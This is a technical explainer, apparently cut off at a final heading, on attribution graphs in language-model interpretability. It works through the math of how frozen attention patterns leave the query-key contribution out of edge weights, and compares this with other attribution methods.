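# Frozen attention patterns in attribution graphs and the missing query-key contribution

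## Attention heads, features and attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how a language model arrived at one output on one piece of text. Its nodes are units of activity inside the model, many of which have a meaning people can read, and its edges show how strongly one unit raised or lowered another. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how to reverse engineer neural networks. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) set out the form of the graph that later studies adopted. They built graphs for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from their employer, Anthropic.

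Attribution graphs show what information an attention head, one component of the model, moved from one word to another, but they take as given which words the head attended to. Understanding why researchers accepted this limitation, and what the graphs miss as a result, requires some technical background.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a more likely next token. Nearly all current large language models are transformers, which first convert each token into a vector called an embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each consisting of an attention layer followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Finally, the unembedding matrix converts the final vector at each position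 into logits.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the running vector at each token position as a communication channel, the residual stream. Every attention head and every MLP reads from the stream, computes something and adds its result back. For one layer, with $o_h$ as the output of head $h$,

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_h o_h, \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

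The stream at any point is therefore the original embedding plus everything that earlier components have written. This matters a great deal for attribution. If a later component reads the stream through a linear map, its reading splits exactly into one share per earlier component. (Transformers also rescale the stream before each read, a step called normalization. Analysts commonly hold the scaling factor at its value on the prompt, which keeps the read linear.)

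The MLP works on each position separately, and only attention moves information between positions. The MLP multiplies the stream by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the stream's width. The entries of the intermediate vector are the neurons, and there are typically four times as many neurons as stream dimensions.

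### One attention head in formulas

An attention layer contains several heads, which run in parallel and each add their own output to the stream. Write $x_q$ for the stream at the query position, the token position that attends, and $x_k$ for the stream at a key position, a position to which it can attend. In these models a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so $k \le q$. The head first computes an attention score for each pair of positions:

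$$s(q,k) = x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$$

The matrix $W_Q$ compresses $x_q$ into a short query vector, often of 64 or 128 numbers. $W_K$ compresses $x_k$ into a key vector of the same length, and the score is the dot product of the two. Implementations also divide the score by a constant, which one can fold into $W_{QK}$. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that rotary position embeddings, which many current models use to encode word order, change the linear maps according to position, so the score also depends on positional information that the residual stream does not contain.

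The softmax function turns the scores for one query position into the attention pattern:

$$A(q,k) = \frac{e^{s(q,k)}}{\sum_{k' \le q} e^{s(q,k')}}$$

These weights are positive and sum to one over the key positions. If three key positions have scores of 3, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Raising one score lowers the weights of all the other positions, even though their scores stay the same.

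Finally, the head uses the weights to mix information from the key positions and writes the result to the stream at the query position:

$$o(q) = \sum_{k \le q} A(q,k)\, W_{OV}\, x_k, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

Here $W_V$ compresses each $x_k$ into a value vector, and $W_O$ expands the mixture back to the width of the stream.

Written this way, the head has two separate parts. $W_{QK}$ affects only the attention pattern, so it determines which positions the head attends to, and $W_{OV}$ determines what the head copies from those positions. Elhage and colleagues call these the QK circuit and the OV circuit, respectively.

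The separation between the QK and OV circuits can make a head promote wrong phrases. Elhage and colleagues studied small models with a single attention layer and no MLPs, and found heads that complete phrases such as "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". A head that raises the probability of both phrases must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The QK circuit can link "keep" to "in" and "at", and the OV circuit can link "keep" to "mind" and "bay", but no part of the head depends on all three words at once.

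The same work contains a thought experiment that has since become standard practice. An analyst runs the model once, stores every head's attention pattern, and then runs the model again with the stored patterns in place of newly computed ones. A pattern held at its value on the prompt in this way is called a frozen attention pattern. In a model without MLPs, and leaving normalization aside, the logits of the second run are a linear function of the tokens, because the output formula is a weighted sum of linear maps when $A(q,k)$ is held constant. The score formula can't be simplified this way because it multiplies two stream vectors, and the softmax then makes every weight depend on every score.

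### Features and the networks that find them

Freezing attention patterns still leaves the MLPs, whose neurons make poor units for a readable diagram because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them. Researchers therefore work with features, which are directions in the model's activations that are active on few inputs and often have a meaning people can understand. They usually infer that meaning from the passages on which the feature is most active and the output tokens it promotes, and they can get it wrong. For example, Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature represented sums ending in 5, but it responds to adding numbers ending in 6 and 9.

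The most common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a network with one wide hidden layer that takes in the activation vector $x$ at one place in the model and tries to output the same vector:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. Training minimizes $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$, where the first term penalizes reconstruction error and the second penalizes using many features. $z$ is much longer than $x$, but the second term keeps it almost entirely zero on any given token. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives a made-up example of how an SAE might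 break the activation on the last word of "Sally threw the ball to me" into features for personal pronouns, indirect objects and playing sports.

An SAE describes what is present at one place in the model, but not how an MLP turned its input into its output, which is more useful for tracing a computation. A transcoder has the same architecture as an SAE, but it learns to reproduce the MLP's output from the MLP's input, so the accuracy term in training becomes $\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert^2$. A researcher can then put the transcoder in the MLP's place. The direct effect of one transcoder feature on a later one at the same token is the first feature's activation, which changes with the input, times a fixed weight. Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether transcoder features are harder to interpret than SAE features. They took 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an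 SAE, both trained on the same layer of a 410-million-parameter model, and judged them without knowing which was which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. That difference is too small to be meaningful in a sample of this size, but the result suggests that transcoder features are not much harder to interpret.

Ameisen and colleagues use a variant, the cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This shortens paths through the graph, because one feature can replace a chain of near-duplicates that reinforce each other from layer to layer. On one analogy prompt, the average path from an input token to the output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with ordinary per-layer ones. However, the graph hides such a chain even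 when the model uses it.

No transcoder reproduces an MLP perfectly. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the 18-layer model's MLPs with their largest transcoder, the altered model's top prediction matched the original's on about half of a varied set of prompts. They chose prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so that trivial predictions would not inflate the figure. To study a single prompt, they therefore add back, at each layer and position, the exact difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's reconstruction. This difference enters the graph as an error node, which feeds into later nodes but has no inputs and no readable meaning. Error nodes sometimes do little harm, but on a scrambled request to write malware, which the model refused, they made up almost all the nodes on the scrambled words, and the researchers could not trace where the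 refusal came from.

It is also not fully settled that transcoder features are the right units. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) builds attribution graphs directly from MLP neurons and compares them with transcoder graphs on 30 prompts. It scores each graph by its replacement score, roughly the share of influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens rather than to error nodes. With 10 to 100 active units, the public Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than the neurons, but another type, TopK transcoders, did not. Some of what these graphs reveal may therefore be available from the model's own neurons, without training a transcoder.

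### What the nodes and edges stand for

The local replacement model is the original model rewritten for one prompt with transcoder features, error terms, frozen attention patterns and frozen normalization. Researchers build it to match the original's outputs exactly on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two models work by the same mechanism. The two models can behave differently once a researcher changes an activation.

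An attribution graph describes the local replacement model's computation on its prompt. Its nodes are the embeddings of the input tokens, the active features (each at a particular layer and position), the error nodes, and the logits of likely next tokens. The graph usually ends at a logit, but *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces graphs back from the score of a linear probe, a direction that researchers use to detect a concept in the residual stream.

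An edge represents one node's direct influence on another, which is the amount it adds or subtracts without passing through a third node. This influence can travel along the residual stream at one token position, or move between positions through the OV circuits of attention heads. Because the local replacement model is linear between one feature and the next, the edges into a feature add up to its total input, apart from any constant bias. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so researchers prune it to the nodes and edges that most influence the output. With the default settings of Ameisen and colleagues, pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the behavior explained by about 20%.

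In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, for example, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Qwen-3 14B, an open model, a text ending in "Someone who handles financial records is", and the model continued with "an". In the attribution graph, features for "accountant" are active on the last word of the prompt, before the model has produced either the article or the noun. Edges run from these features to features that promote "a" or "an", and from those to the logit for "an". This suggests that the model selected the noun first and then the article to match.

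A graph like this is a hypothesis, and the usual way to test it is steering, which means scaling a feature up or down inside the running model to see what changes. When Hanna and Ameisen set the features for the planned noun to zero across a set of similar prompts, the models became worse at producing "an". Where a model had wrongly written "a", multiplying those features by five often corrected it. Neither change had much effect on nouns that take "a". This fits the idea that "a" is the default and that the noun features matter mainly when the model needs "an".

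In the accountant case, the interesting steps all happen at one position, through features that the graph shows. Other outputs depend on a head attending to the right earlier token. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after a second "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku supplies "Sally", and the attribution graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to that output. The edge shows that the model copied the name from there, but the graph has no node or edge for the query-key match that made a head attend to that token rather than another.

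## How edges are computed when attention patterns are frozen

The Aunt Sally graph lacks a query-key match because of how researchers compute edges. Ameisen and colleagues wanted each edge to be an exact quantity, which is possible if influence is linear, so that doubling one feature doubles its contribution to the next. A transformer isn't linear, so they rewrote it for each prompt as a model that is linear everywhere except inside the features.

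### What stays constant in the local replacement model

The result is the local replacement model. It changes three parts of the original and leaves the rest alone:

| Part of the model | Original model | Local replacement model |
|---|---|---|
| MLPs | Nonlinear function of the residual stream | Transcoder features plus a constant error term |
| Attention patterns | Softmax of scores that depend on the stream | Constant, at their values on the prompt |
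| Normalization | Division by a number that depends on the stream | Division by a constant, at its value on the prompt |
| OV circuits and residual connections | Linear | The same as in the original |

The only nonlinear step left is each feature's activation function. Ameisen and colleagues use a JumpReLU, which outputs zero if its input is below a threshold and otherwise passes the input through unchanged.

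With attention patterns frozen, the local replacement model still matches the original model's outputs exactly on the prompt. If a head's softmax gives some position a weight of 0.6, the frozen head uses a stored 0.6 and writes the same vector to the residual stream. The head's contribution from position $k$ to position $q$ is $A(q,k)\,W_{OV}\,x_k$. In the original model, a change to $x_k$ can alter both the weight $A(q,k)$ and the vector $W_{OV}\,x_k$. The local replacement model counts only the change in the vector, so its edges omit any effect a feature has on where the head attends.

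In code, freezing is done with a stop-gradient, which passes a number forward as usual but treats it as a constant when the software computes derivatives. Hanna and Ameisen use PyTorch's `.detach()` to apply it to the attention patterns, the normalization denominators and the feature activations.

Ameisen and colleagues also keep attention patterns fixed when they test a graph by perturbing features. One of their prompts is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The graph links features for "Digital" and "Analytics" to features that promote "DA". When the researchers set the features for either word to the negative of their original values, the "DA" features became less active, as expected from the graph. This experiment does test the transcoder, because the original model's MLPs process the perturbed stream and could have responded differently.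 But it can't show whether the word features also influence where heads attend, because the attention patterns are fixed.

Even with the attention patterns frozen, an edge that is exact for the local replacement model is only approximate for the original model. In a broader set of perturbations, the researchers could predict effects a few layers downstream reasonably well, but effects many layers downstream much less well.

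### Deriving the edge weight

Take a source feature $s$ that is active at position $k$. It has an activation $a_s$ and a decoder vector $d_s$, which is the direction it writes in, so it adds $a_s d_s$ to the residual stream at that position. A target feature $t$ reads the stream at position $q$ in a later layer. Its encoder vector $e_t$ is the direction it reads, and its pre-activation, the number that goes into the activation function, is

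$$h_t = e_t^\top x_q + b_t$$

where $x_q$ is the stream at the point where the target reads it and $b_t$ is a bias. (The constant normalization factor can be folded into $e_t$.)

Everything between the source's write and the target's read is linear, apart from other features. A single matrix $J_{s \to t}$ therefore describes how a vector added to the stream at the source shows up in the stream at the target. This matrix is a Jacobian, a table of the partial derivatives of each entry of the target's stream with respect to each entry of the source's. Researchers compute it with stop-gradients on the attention patterns, the normalization denominators and the MLP outputs. The edge from $s$ to $t$ is then

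$$E_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = e_t^\top J_{s \to t}\, d_s$$

The matrix maps $d_s$, the vector the source writes, to the target's position and layer. The edge weight is the dot product of the mapped vector with the target's encoder vector, multiplied by the source's activation.

The stop-gradient on the MLP outputs limits each edge to the source's direct effect on the target. If a source raises a third feature, which then raises the target, the graph already shows this as two edges. Letting derivatives flow through the MLPs would count that route again in the edge from source to target.

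A cross-layer transcoder feature has a separate decoder vector $d_s^{\ell}$ for each layer $\ell$ that it writes to, so its edge is a sum over the layers from its own up to the last one before the target:

$$E_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} e_t^\top J_{\ell \to t}\, d_s^{\ell}$$

For edges from a token embedding or an error node, the stored vector replaces $a_s d_s$. For edges into an output token, Hanna and Ameisen replace $e_t$ with that token's unembedding vector minus the average unembedding vector, so the edge measures how much the source raises the token's logit relative to the average logit over the vocabulary.

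### Expanding the Jacobian into paths

The Jacobian looks opaque, but its contents are simple. A single attention layer carries a vector from position $k$ to position $q$ through the map

$$\delta_{qk}\, I + \sum_h A_h(q,k)\, W_{OV}^h$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\delta_{qk}$ is 1 if $q = k$ and 0 otherwise. The identity term is the residual connection, which passes the vector to the next layer unchanged. Each head adds a transformed copy of the vector, scaled by the head's attention weight on position $k$ for the prompt.

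To get from the source to the target, one multiplies these maps together, one per attention layer, and sums over all the positions the vector could pass through on the way. Multiplying out the product gives a sum over paths:

$$J_{s \to t} = \sum_p \pi_p, \qquad \pi_p = \pi_{p,n} \cdots \pi_{p,2}\, \pi_{p,1}$$

There are $n$ attention layers between the source and the target. Each step $\pi_{p,i}$ is the identity if the path stays on the residual connection in that layer, or $A_h(q',k')\,W_{OV}^h$ if the path goes through head $h$ from position $k'$ to position $q'$. With two layers, for example, a path can go through no heads, one head in either layer, or one head in each layer. A path through two heads is scaled by the product of their attention weights, so long chains of heads contribute little unless every head in the chain attends strongly.

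The number of paths grows quickly. Suppose that ten attention layers with eight heads each lie between the two features, and that the target is five tokens after the source. Then 80 paths go through exactly one head, and 17,280 go through exactly two. A single edge in the graph sums the contributions of all the paths.

If the source and target are at the same position, one path between them uses only residual connections. For an ordinary transcoder, the weight of this path is $e_t^\top d_s$ for every prompt. Paths through attention heads depend on attention weights, which vary between prompts, so the same two features can have a strong edge in one graph and none in another, even if the source is equally active in both.

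A small example shows how the parts combine. Suppose a source feature has an activation of 3, and the target is at a later position, with one attention layer between them. No residual connection joins two different positions, so the edge depends entirely on the heads in that layer. Only two of them attend to the source's position:

- The first head gives it a weight of 0.6. The head's OV readout, $e_t^\top W_{OV}\, d_s$, is 0.5.
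- The second head gives it a weight of 0.2, with an OV readout of −0.4.

The edge is

$$E_{s \to t} = 3 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 + 3 \times 0.2 \times (-0.4) = 0.90 - 0.24 = 0.66$$

The graph shows only the total of 0.66, although one can also compute each head's share. If the source's activation doubled to 6, the local replacement model would give an edge of 1.32. In the original model, the higher activation might also change how much attention the source's position receives, so the true effect could be quite different from 1.32.

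### One backward pass for each target

The edges into a target all involve the same row vector, $e_t^\top J$. Backpropagation computes this vector for every earlier layer and position at once, without listing the paths or writing down the Jacobian.

Hanna and Ameisen start with the target's encoder vector, insert it as a gradient at the point where the target reads the stream, and run the model backward with the stop-gradients in place. This gives a gradient vector at every point where an earlier node could have written to the stream. The edge from each of those nodes is the dot product of the gradient at that point and the vector the node wrote, which for a feature is its activation times its decoder vector. One backward pass gives all the edges into one target, and repeating it for every target fills in the graph.

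Computing the edges takes one backward pass per active feature. Ameisen and colleagues report around a hundred active features per token position, so a prompt of 50 tokens would need about 5,000 backward passes. To save time, an analyst can start from the output tokens, process the features that most influence them first, and stop after a set number. Hanna and Ameisen stop at 7,500 features, and building a graph takes them from a few seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model to a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one.

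Together with the biases, the edges into a target add up to its pre-activation:

$$h_t = b + \sum_s E_{s \to t}$$

The sum runs over all earlier features, token embeddings and error nodes, and $b$ is the total of the target's own bias and any other constants that reach it, such as the biases of earlier transcoders. Suppose the target in the example above also receives 0.40 from a token embedding and −0.10 from an error node, and that $b$ is −0.20. Its pre-activation is then $0.66 + 0.40 - 0.10 - 0.20 = 0.76$. If that is above the feature's threshold, its activation is also 0.76.

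Each term in the sum already includes the source activation. Ameisen and colleagues describe the pre-activation as the sum of the incoming edges, but their formula sums only the weights $w_{s \to t}$, so this is easy to get wrong. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) includes the activations in the sum, which matches the definition of an edge.

### How freezing became standard practice

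Freezing attention patterns, as Elhage and colleagues did, splits the problem of understanding a transformer in two. Researchers can first ask what the model does given where its heads attend, and then why they attend there. To apply this approach to full language models, researchers needed a way to trace computation through the MLPs while preserving linearity. In 2024, two groups used transcoders to do this.

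Dunefsky and colleagues derived the contribution of one token to a later feature through one head, which is the one-head path in the expansion above. They noticed that the expression $A(q,k)\,W_{OV}^\top e_t$ behaves like an encoder vector. It gives the direction at the earlier position that contributes to the target feature through that head. They could therefore find the features at that position that match this direction, and repeat the process until they reached the input tokens.

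They acknowledged that this leaves out the QK circuit, through which earlier components can also influence a target, and that the combined effect of the QK and OV circuits can be very nonlinear. They followed Elhage and colleagues in treating the attention patterns as fixed, and argued that knowing what information a head takes from each token is still extremely useful.

One of their case studies supports that argument. They picked a random transcoder feature in the ninth layer of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, and tried to work out what it responds to without reading any of the text that activates it. Semicolon features contributed from the current token, and features for a surname, a year and an opening parenthesis contributed from earlier positions through attention heads. They guessed that the feature responds to semicolons in citations such as "(Vaswani et al. 2017; Elhage et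 al. 2021)", and the texts that activate it most confirmed this. A graph with frozen attention patterns can answer this kind of question because it concerns what information the feature uses.

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built a similar graph for GPT-2 small in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. They used SAEs on the token embeddings and attention outputs as well as transcoders for the MLPs. They stated that the graph is linear only when attention scores are fixed, and they examined the scores of important heads in a second step.

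One of their examples, a feature that is active on tokens inside square brackets, shows why it helps to have edges that add up to a feature's total activation. On nested brackets, an opening-bracket feature contributed between 103% and 314% of the inside-bracket feature's activation, depending on the token. Shares can exceed 100% because other contributions are negative, and here most of the suppression came from a closing-bracket feature. The share was highest on a token after an inner pair of brackets had closed but before the outer pair had. On average, 84% of the opening-bracket feature's contribution came through a single head.

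Ge and colleagues also changed how to prune the graph. The usual approach is to compute every node's contribution to the output and then discard the nodes with small contributions. But some of the remaining nodes' scores may come from paths through discarded nodes. Ge and colleagues instead remove a weak node during the backward pass, as soon as its score is known, so earlier nodes get no credit for paths through it. They compared the two approaches on 20 prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model should complete with "Mary". For graphs of the same size, their method consistently recovered more of the correct answer's logit.

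In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues combined these ideas with cross-layer transcoders, error nodes and a pruning method that uses the whole graph. Their algorithm had no public code at first. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) then released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that implements it, and tested the library on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Earlier open-source work on feature circuits had only covered models with up to 2 billion.

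The library takes a model, a set of transcoders and a prompt, and returns a table of every node's direct effect on every other node. By default, it explains the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if a smaller number covers 95% of the probability. Users can then prune the graph, label its features and steer them. The website Neuronpedia offers the same tools to people who don't write code.

Hanna and colleagues explain the appeal of freezing by comparing it with two alternatives. The first is to set each feature to zero in turn and measure how the output changes, but this requires a separate run of the model for every active feature, which takes a lot of compute even for small models. The second is to estimate the effects from ordinary gradients, which is fast but less accurate, because a gradient only describes small changes when the model is nonlinear. With the nonlinearities frozen,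 a gradient times an activation gives the exact direct effect and requires only one backward pass per target. They also acknowledge that circuits found this way often fail to capture features relevant to attention.

### Frozen attention in 2026

Researchers continued to freeze attention patterns in 2026, including in models that handle more than text. Hanna and Ameisen's study of planning uses circuit-tracer throughout. They note that their edge values are exact only when attention patterns and normalization denominators are held fixed, and say that ignoring contributions to these quantities is often useful in practice. This seems reasonable for the accountant example, since its main steps share one token position.

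Yang and colleagues traced circuits in Gemma-3-4B, an open model that accepts images and text. A separate vision encoder turns each image into 256 tokens, which the language model processes alongside the prompt's text. They trained a transcoder for each of the language model's 34 MLPs and computed edges with the formula above. In this model, image tokens can attend to both earlier and later image tokens, so paths can run in both directions within the image. The same formula applies because each frozen attention weight is a constant, regardless of which positions it connects.

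They do use attention to help people label features. It's hard to tell what a feature responds to when it is active on an image token rather than a word, so they draw heat maps of the image regions that the vision encoder attends to. These maps don't explain why a head in the language model attended to one token rather than another.

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) extended the technique to FLUX.1[schnell], a diffusion model that turns random noise into an image over several denoising steps. Each graph explains the pre-activation of one feature at one position and one step, rather than a whole image. The substitutions are the same as for language models, except that the researchers also store a correction for the tiny rounding differences from recomputing the attention output with frozen patterns.

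These graphs cover 1,024 image positions and 512 text positions, far more than a short text prompt has. A typical graph for an image feature has about 10,000 nodes before the researchers merge copies of the same feature at different positions. They therefore limit each graph to 1,000 backward passes, which take about 40 minutes on one high-end graphics processor. Merging preserves the total contribution, but it can hide cases where a feature's effects at different positions cancel out.

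Mazur and colleagues used these graphs to show that features in early denoising steps depend more on the prompt, while those in later steps depend more on the image so far, which agrees with earlier research. In the part of the model they studied, text and image tokens have separate MLPs and interact only through attention. Every edge from a text feature to an image feature therefore passes through at least one frozen attention pattern, and the graph can't show why that part of the image attended to that word.

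## What freezing leaves out

An edge in an attribution graph includes a feature's effect on the content that attention heads copy, but not its effect on where they attend. The missing part has an exact formula, which shows when freezing is harmless and when an edge can be badly wrong.

### Two ways to change a head's output

A head's output at the query position is $o(q) = \sum_k A(q,k)\,W_{OV}\,x_k$. Suppose a small change to some earlier feature changes each $x_k$ by $dx_k$. Both factors in the sum can respond, so the product rule gives two terms:

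$$do(q) = \underbrace{\sum_k A(q,k)\,W_{OV}\,dx_k}_{\text{value term}} + \underbrace{\sum_k dA(q,k)\,W_{OV}\,x_k}_{\text{pattern term}}$$

The value term is the change in a head's output when the content at each position changes but the attention weights don't, while the pattern term is the change due to different weights on the same content. Freezing sets every $dA(q,k)$ to zero, so the graph includes the full value term but omits the pattern term.

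To express the pattern term through features, one needs the derivative of the softmax:

$$\frac{\partial A(q,k)}{\partial s(q,j)} = A(q,k)\,\big(\delta_{kj} - A(q,j)\big)$$

As before, $\delta_{kj}$ is 1 if $k = j$ and 0 otherwise. Adding up the effects of all the score changes gives

$$dA(q,k) = A(q,k)\Big(ds(q,k) - \sum_j A(q,j)\,ds(q,j)\Big)$$

A position gains weight only if its score rises by more than the attention-weighted average. When this expression goes into the pattern term, the average multiplies $\sum_k A(q,k)\,W_{OV}\,x_k$, which is just $o(q)$. The pattern term therefore simplifies to

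$$\sum_k A(q,k)\,ds(q,k)\,\big(W_{OV}\,x_k - o(q)\big)$$

Each key position's contribution to the pattern term is the product of its current weight, the change in its score, and the difference between its content and the head's current output. The term is zero if every position the head attends to holds the same content, because the output is then the same however the head divides its attention. It is also zero if all the scores change by the same amount.

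The score is a product of two stream vectors, so its change has two parts as well:

$$ds(q,k) = \underbrace{dx_q^\top W_{QK}\,x_k}_{\text{query side}} + \underbrace{x_q^\top W_{QK}\,dx_k}_{\text{key side}}$$

A feature at the query position can change the scores of all the key positions at once. A feature at a key position changes only that position's score for a given query, but it can do so for every later query too. The size of either change depends on the features at the other position, so the same key-side feature may attract a lot of attention from one query and none from another.

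### A feature with no edge and a large effect

A small example shows how much an edge can leave out. The value readout of position $k$, $v_k = e_t^\top W_{OV}\,x_k$, is what a target feature would receive from that position if the head attended only to it. The target's total readout from the head is $r = \sum_k A(q,k)\,v_k$.

Suppose there are two key positions. The first has a score of 2 and a value readout of 1, and the second has 0 for both. The softmax gives them weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the target's readout is 0.88.

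Now suppose a single feature at the first position supplies the whole score of 2, while other features there supply the content that the target reads. The first feature has no value content for this target, so its edge through the head is 0. But if we remove it from the model, both scores become 0, both weights become 0.5, and the readout falls from 0.88 to 0.50. The graph therefore omits the feature's effect of 0.38 on the target's input.

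Freezing would have been harmless if the same feature had also supplied the content. Its edge would then be 0.88, and removing the feature would lower the readout from 0.88 to 0, a drop equal to the edge. Freezing causes a problem when one feature attracts the attention and another supplies the content. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this happens in their "National Digital Analytics Group" graph, where "National" has very little influence on the output "DAG", perhaps because the word mainly influences attention patterns.

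One might hope to repair the graph by adding the pattern term to each edge. In the example, removing the feature changes the first score by −2, so the formula gives

$$0.88 \times (-2) \times (1 - 0.88) \approx -0.21$$

This is only a little over half of the true fall of 0.38, because removing a feature is not a small change. The estimate gets worse as the head attends more firmly to the first position:

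| Score that the feature supplies | Readout with the feature | True fall on removal | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.003 |

At a score of 8, the head attends almost entirely to the first position, and a slightly lower score would barely change that. The gradient is therefore close to zero, even though removing the feature would halve the readout.

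### Letting gradients pass through attention

Some attribution methods don't freeze attention, so they face this problem. Most of them approximate activation patching, in which a researcher replaces one component's activation with its value from another prompt and measures how the output changes. Exact patching requires a separate run for every component. Attribution patching instead estimates each effect by multiplying the change in an activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation, which covers all the components with two forward passes and one backward pass.

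Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found that attribution patching often gives low scores to components that matter, especially the query and key vectors of attention heads. One cause is the flat part of the softmax, as in the last rows of the table. They fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly with the new query or key and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. In the worked example, this gives the true fall of 0.38, because everything after the softmax is linear. Correcting all the queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes. In a test on Pythia-12B, an open 12-billion-parameter model, the method found many of the components that attribution patching had missed. However, a key vector combines everything a head reads from a position, so the method can show that the key mattered but not which feature in it did.

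Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, worked with SAE features instead, looking for small networks of readable features that cause a behavior. They used a version of integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several values of a feature's activation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the estimate for a feature as

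$$\Delta a \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a' + \frac{i}{n}\Delta a}$$

Here $a'$ is the feature's activation on a contrasting prompt, $\Delta a$ is the difference between its activation on the original prompt and $a'$, and $m$ is a measure of the output, such as the difference between two logits. The gradients come from the full model, so they include the effects of changing attention patterns. In the worked example, ten steps from zero up to the feature's actual activation give an estimate of 0.37, close to the true 0.38. This takes ten backward passes instead of one.

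Even an accurate estimate for one feature can mislead if two positions hold the same information. Suppose two key positions each have a score of 3 and a value readout of 1, and a third has 0 for both. Setting one of the high scores to zero lowers the readout by only 0.02, because the head shifts its attention to the other position with the same content. Setting both to zero lowers it by 0.31. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) calls this attention self-repair, proves that the gradient with respect to such a score is close to zero even when the gradient with respect to the attention weight is large, and proposes a modified gradient to deal with this. The score's gradient is small because the pattern term depends on the difference between the content at a position and the head's output, which are almost the same at both high-scoring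 positions.

Including the pattern term also has a drawback, because the contributions no longer add up to what the target receives. In the worked example, the features that supply the content contribute 0.88. Multiplying each activation by its gradient adds 0.21 for the key-side feature and 0.21 for whatever it matches on the query side. The total is 1.30, but the target receives only 0.88.

This is one reason to freeze attention even in methods that don't use transcoders. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradients in attribution patching with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that passes an output's score backward through the network under rules designed to preserve the total. One of the rules in *RelP* for transformers treats attention weights as constants.

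They did not freeze attention patterns in their experiments. According to their appendix, they used rules for normalization, activation functions, linear layers and, where a model has them, multiplicative gates, but no special rule for attention in any model. Their results therefore don't show whether freezing attention patterns helps or hurts.

RelP's other rules help a great deal outside attention. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and ordinary attribution patching with exact activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts about who received an object. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the exact effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. For attention outputs, the two methods' correlations differed by less than 0.04 in six of the eight models, and RelP did slightly worse in GPT-2 small. The researchers suggest that choosing the attention rules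 more carefully could improve RelP's results there.

Arora and colleagues developed a similar method at the same time, also called RelP, but theirs does freeze attention patterns. They then test the circuits it finds in the original model, where attention patterns can change, so their results are much more informative about freezing. On a subject-verb agreement task, about 200 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough to reproduce the model's behavior almost perfectly. On a benchmark that measures how far a circuit's behavior is from the full model's, frozen RelP and the best method with ordinary gradients both had an average score of 0.08 (lower is better). On multiple-choice questions, where one might expect attention to matter most, frozen RelP did slightly worse than ordinary gradients (0.11 against 0.09), but it did slightly better on harder science questions (0.15 against 0.18).

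So freezing doesn't seem to make it much harder to find which components matter on these tasks. These results are weaker evidence for the individual edges of an attribution graph, because a component that influences an attention pattern may also matter through another route, and a frozen method can then rank it highly for the wrong reason. In the verb task, the researchers also replaced the neurons outside the circuit with their average activations over similar sentences rather than with zeros. Those averages may preserve whatever makes the heads attend to the subject.

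Methods that leave attention unfrozen don't explain attention patterns either. They give one number for a feature's total effect, which combines the value term and the pattern term. If a feature has an effect of 0.38, we can't tell from that number alone whether a head copied the feature or attended to its position because of it.

### Why the usual checks miss the omission

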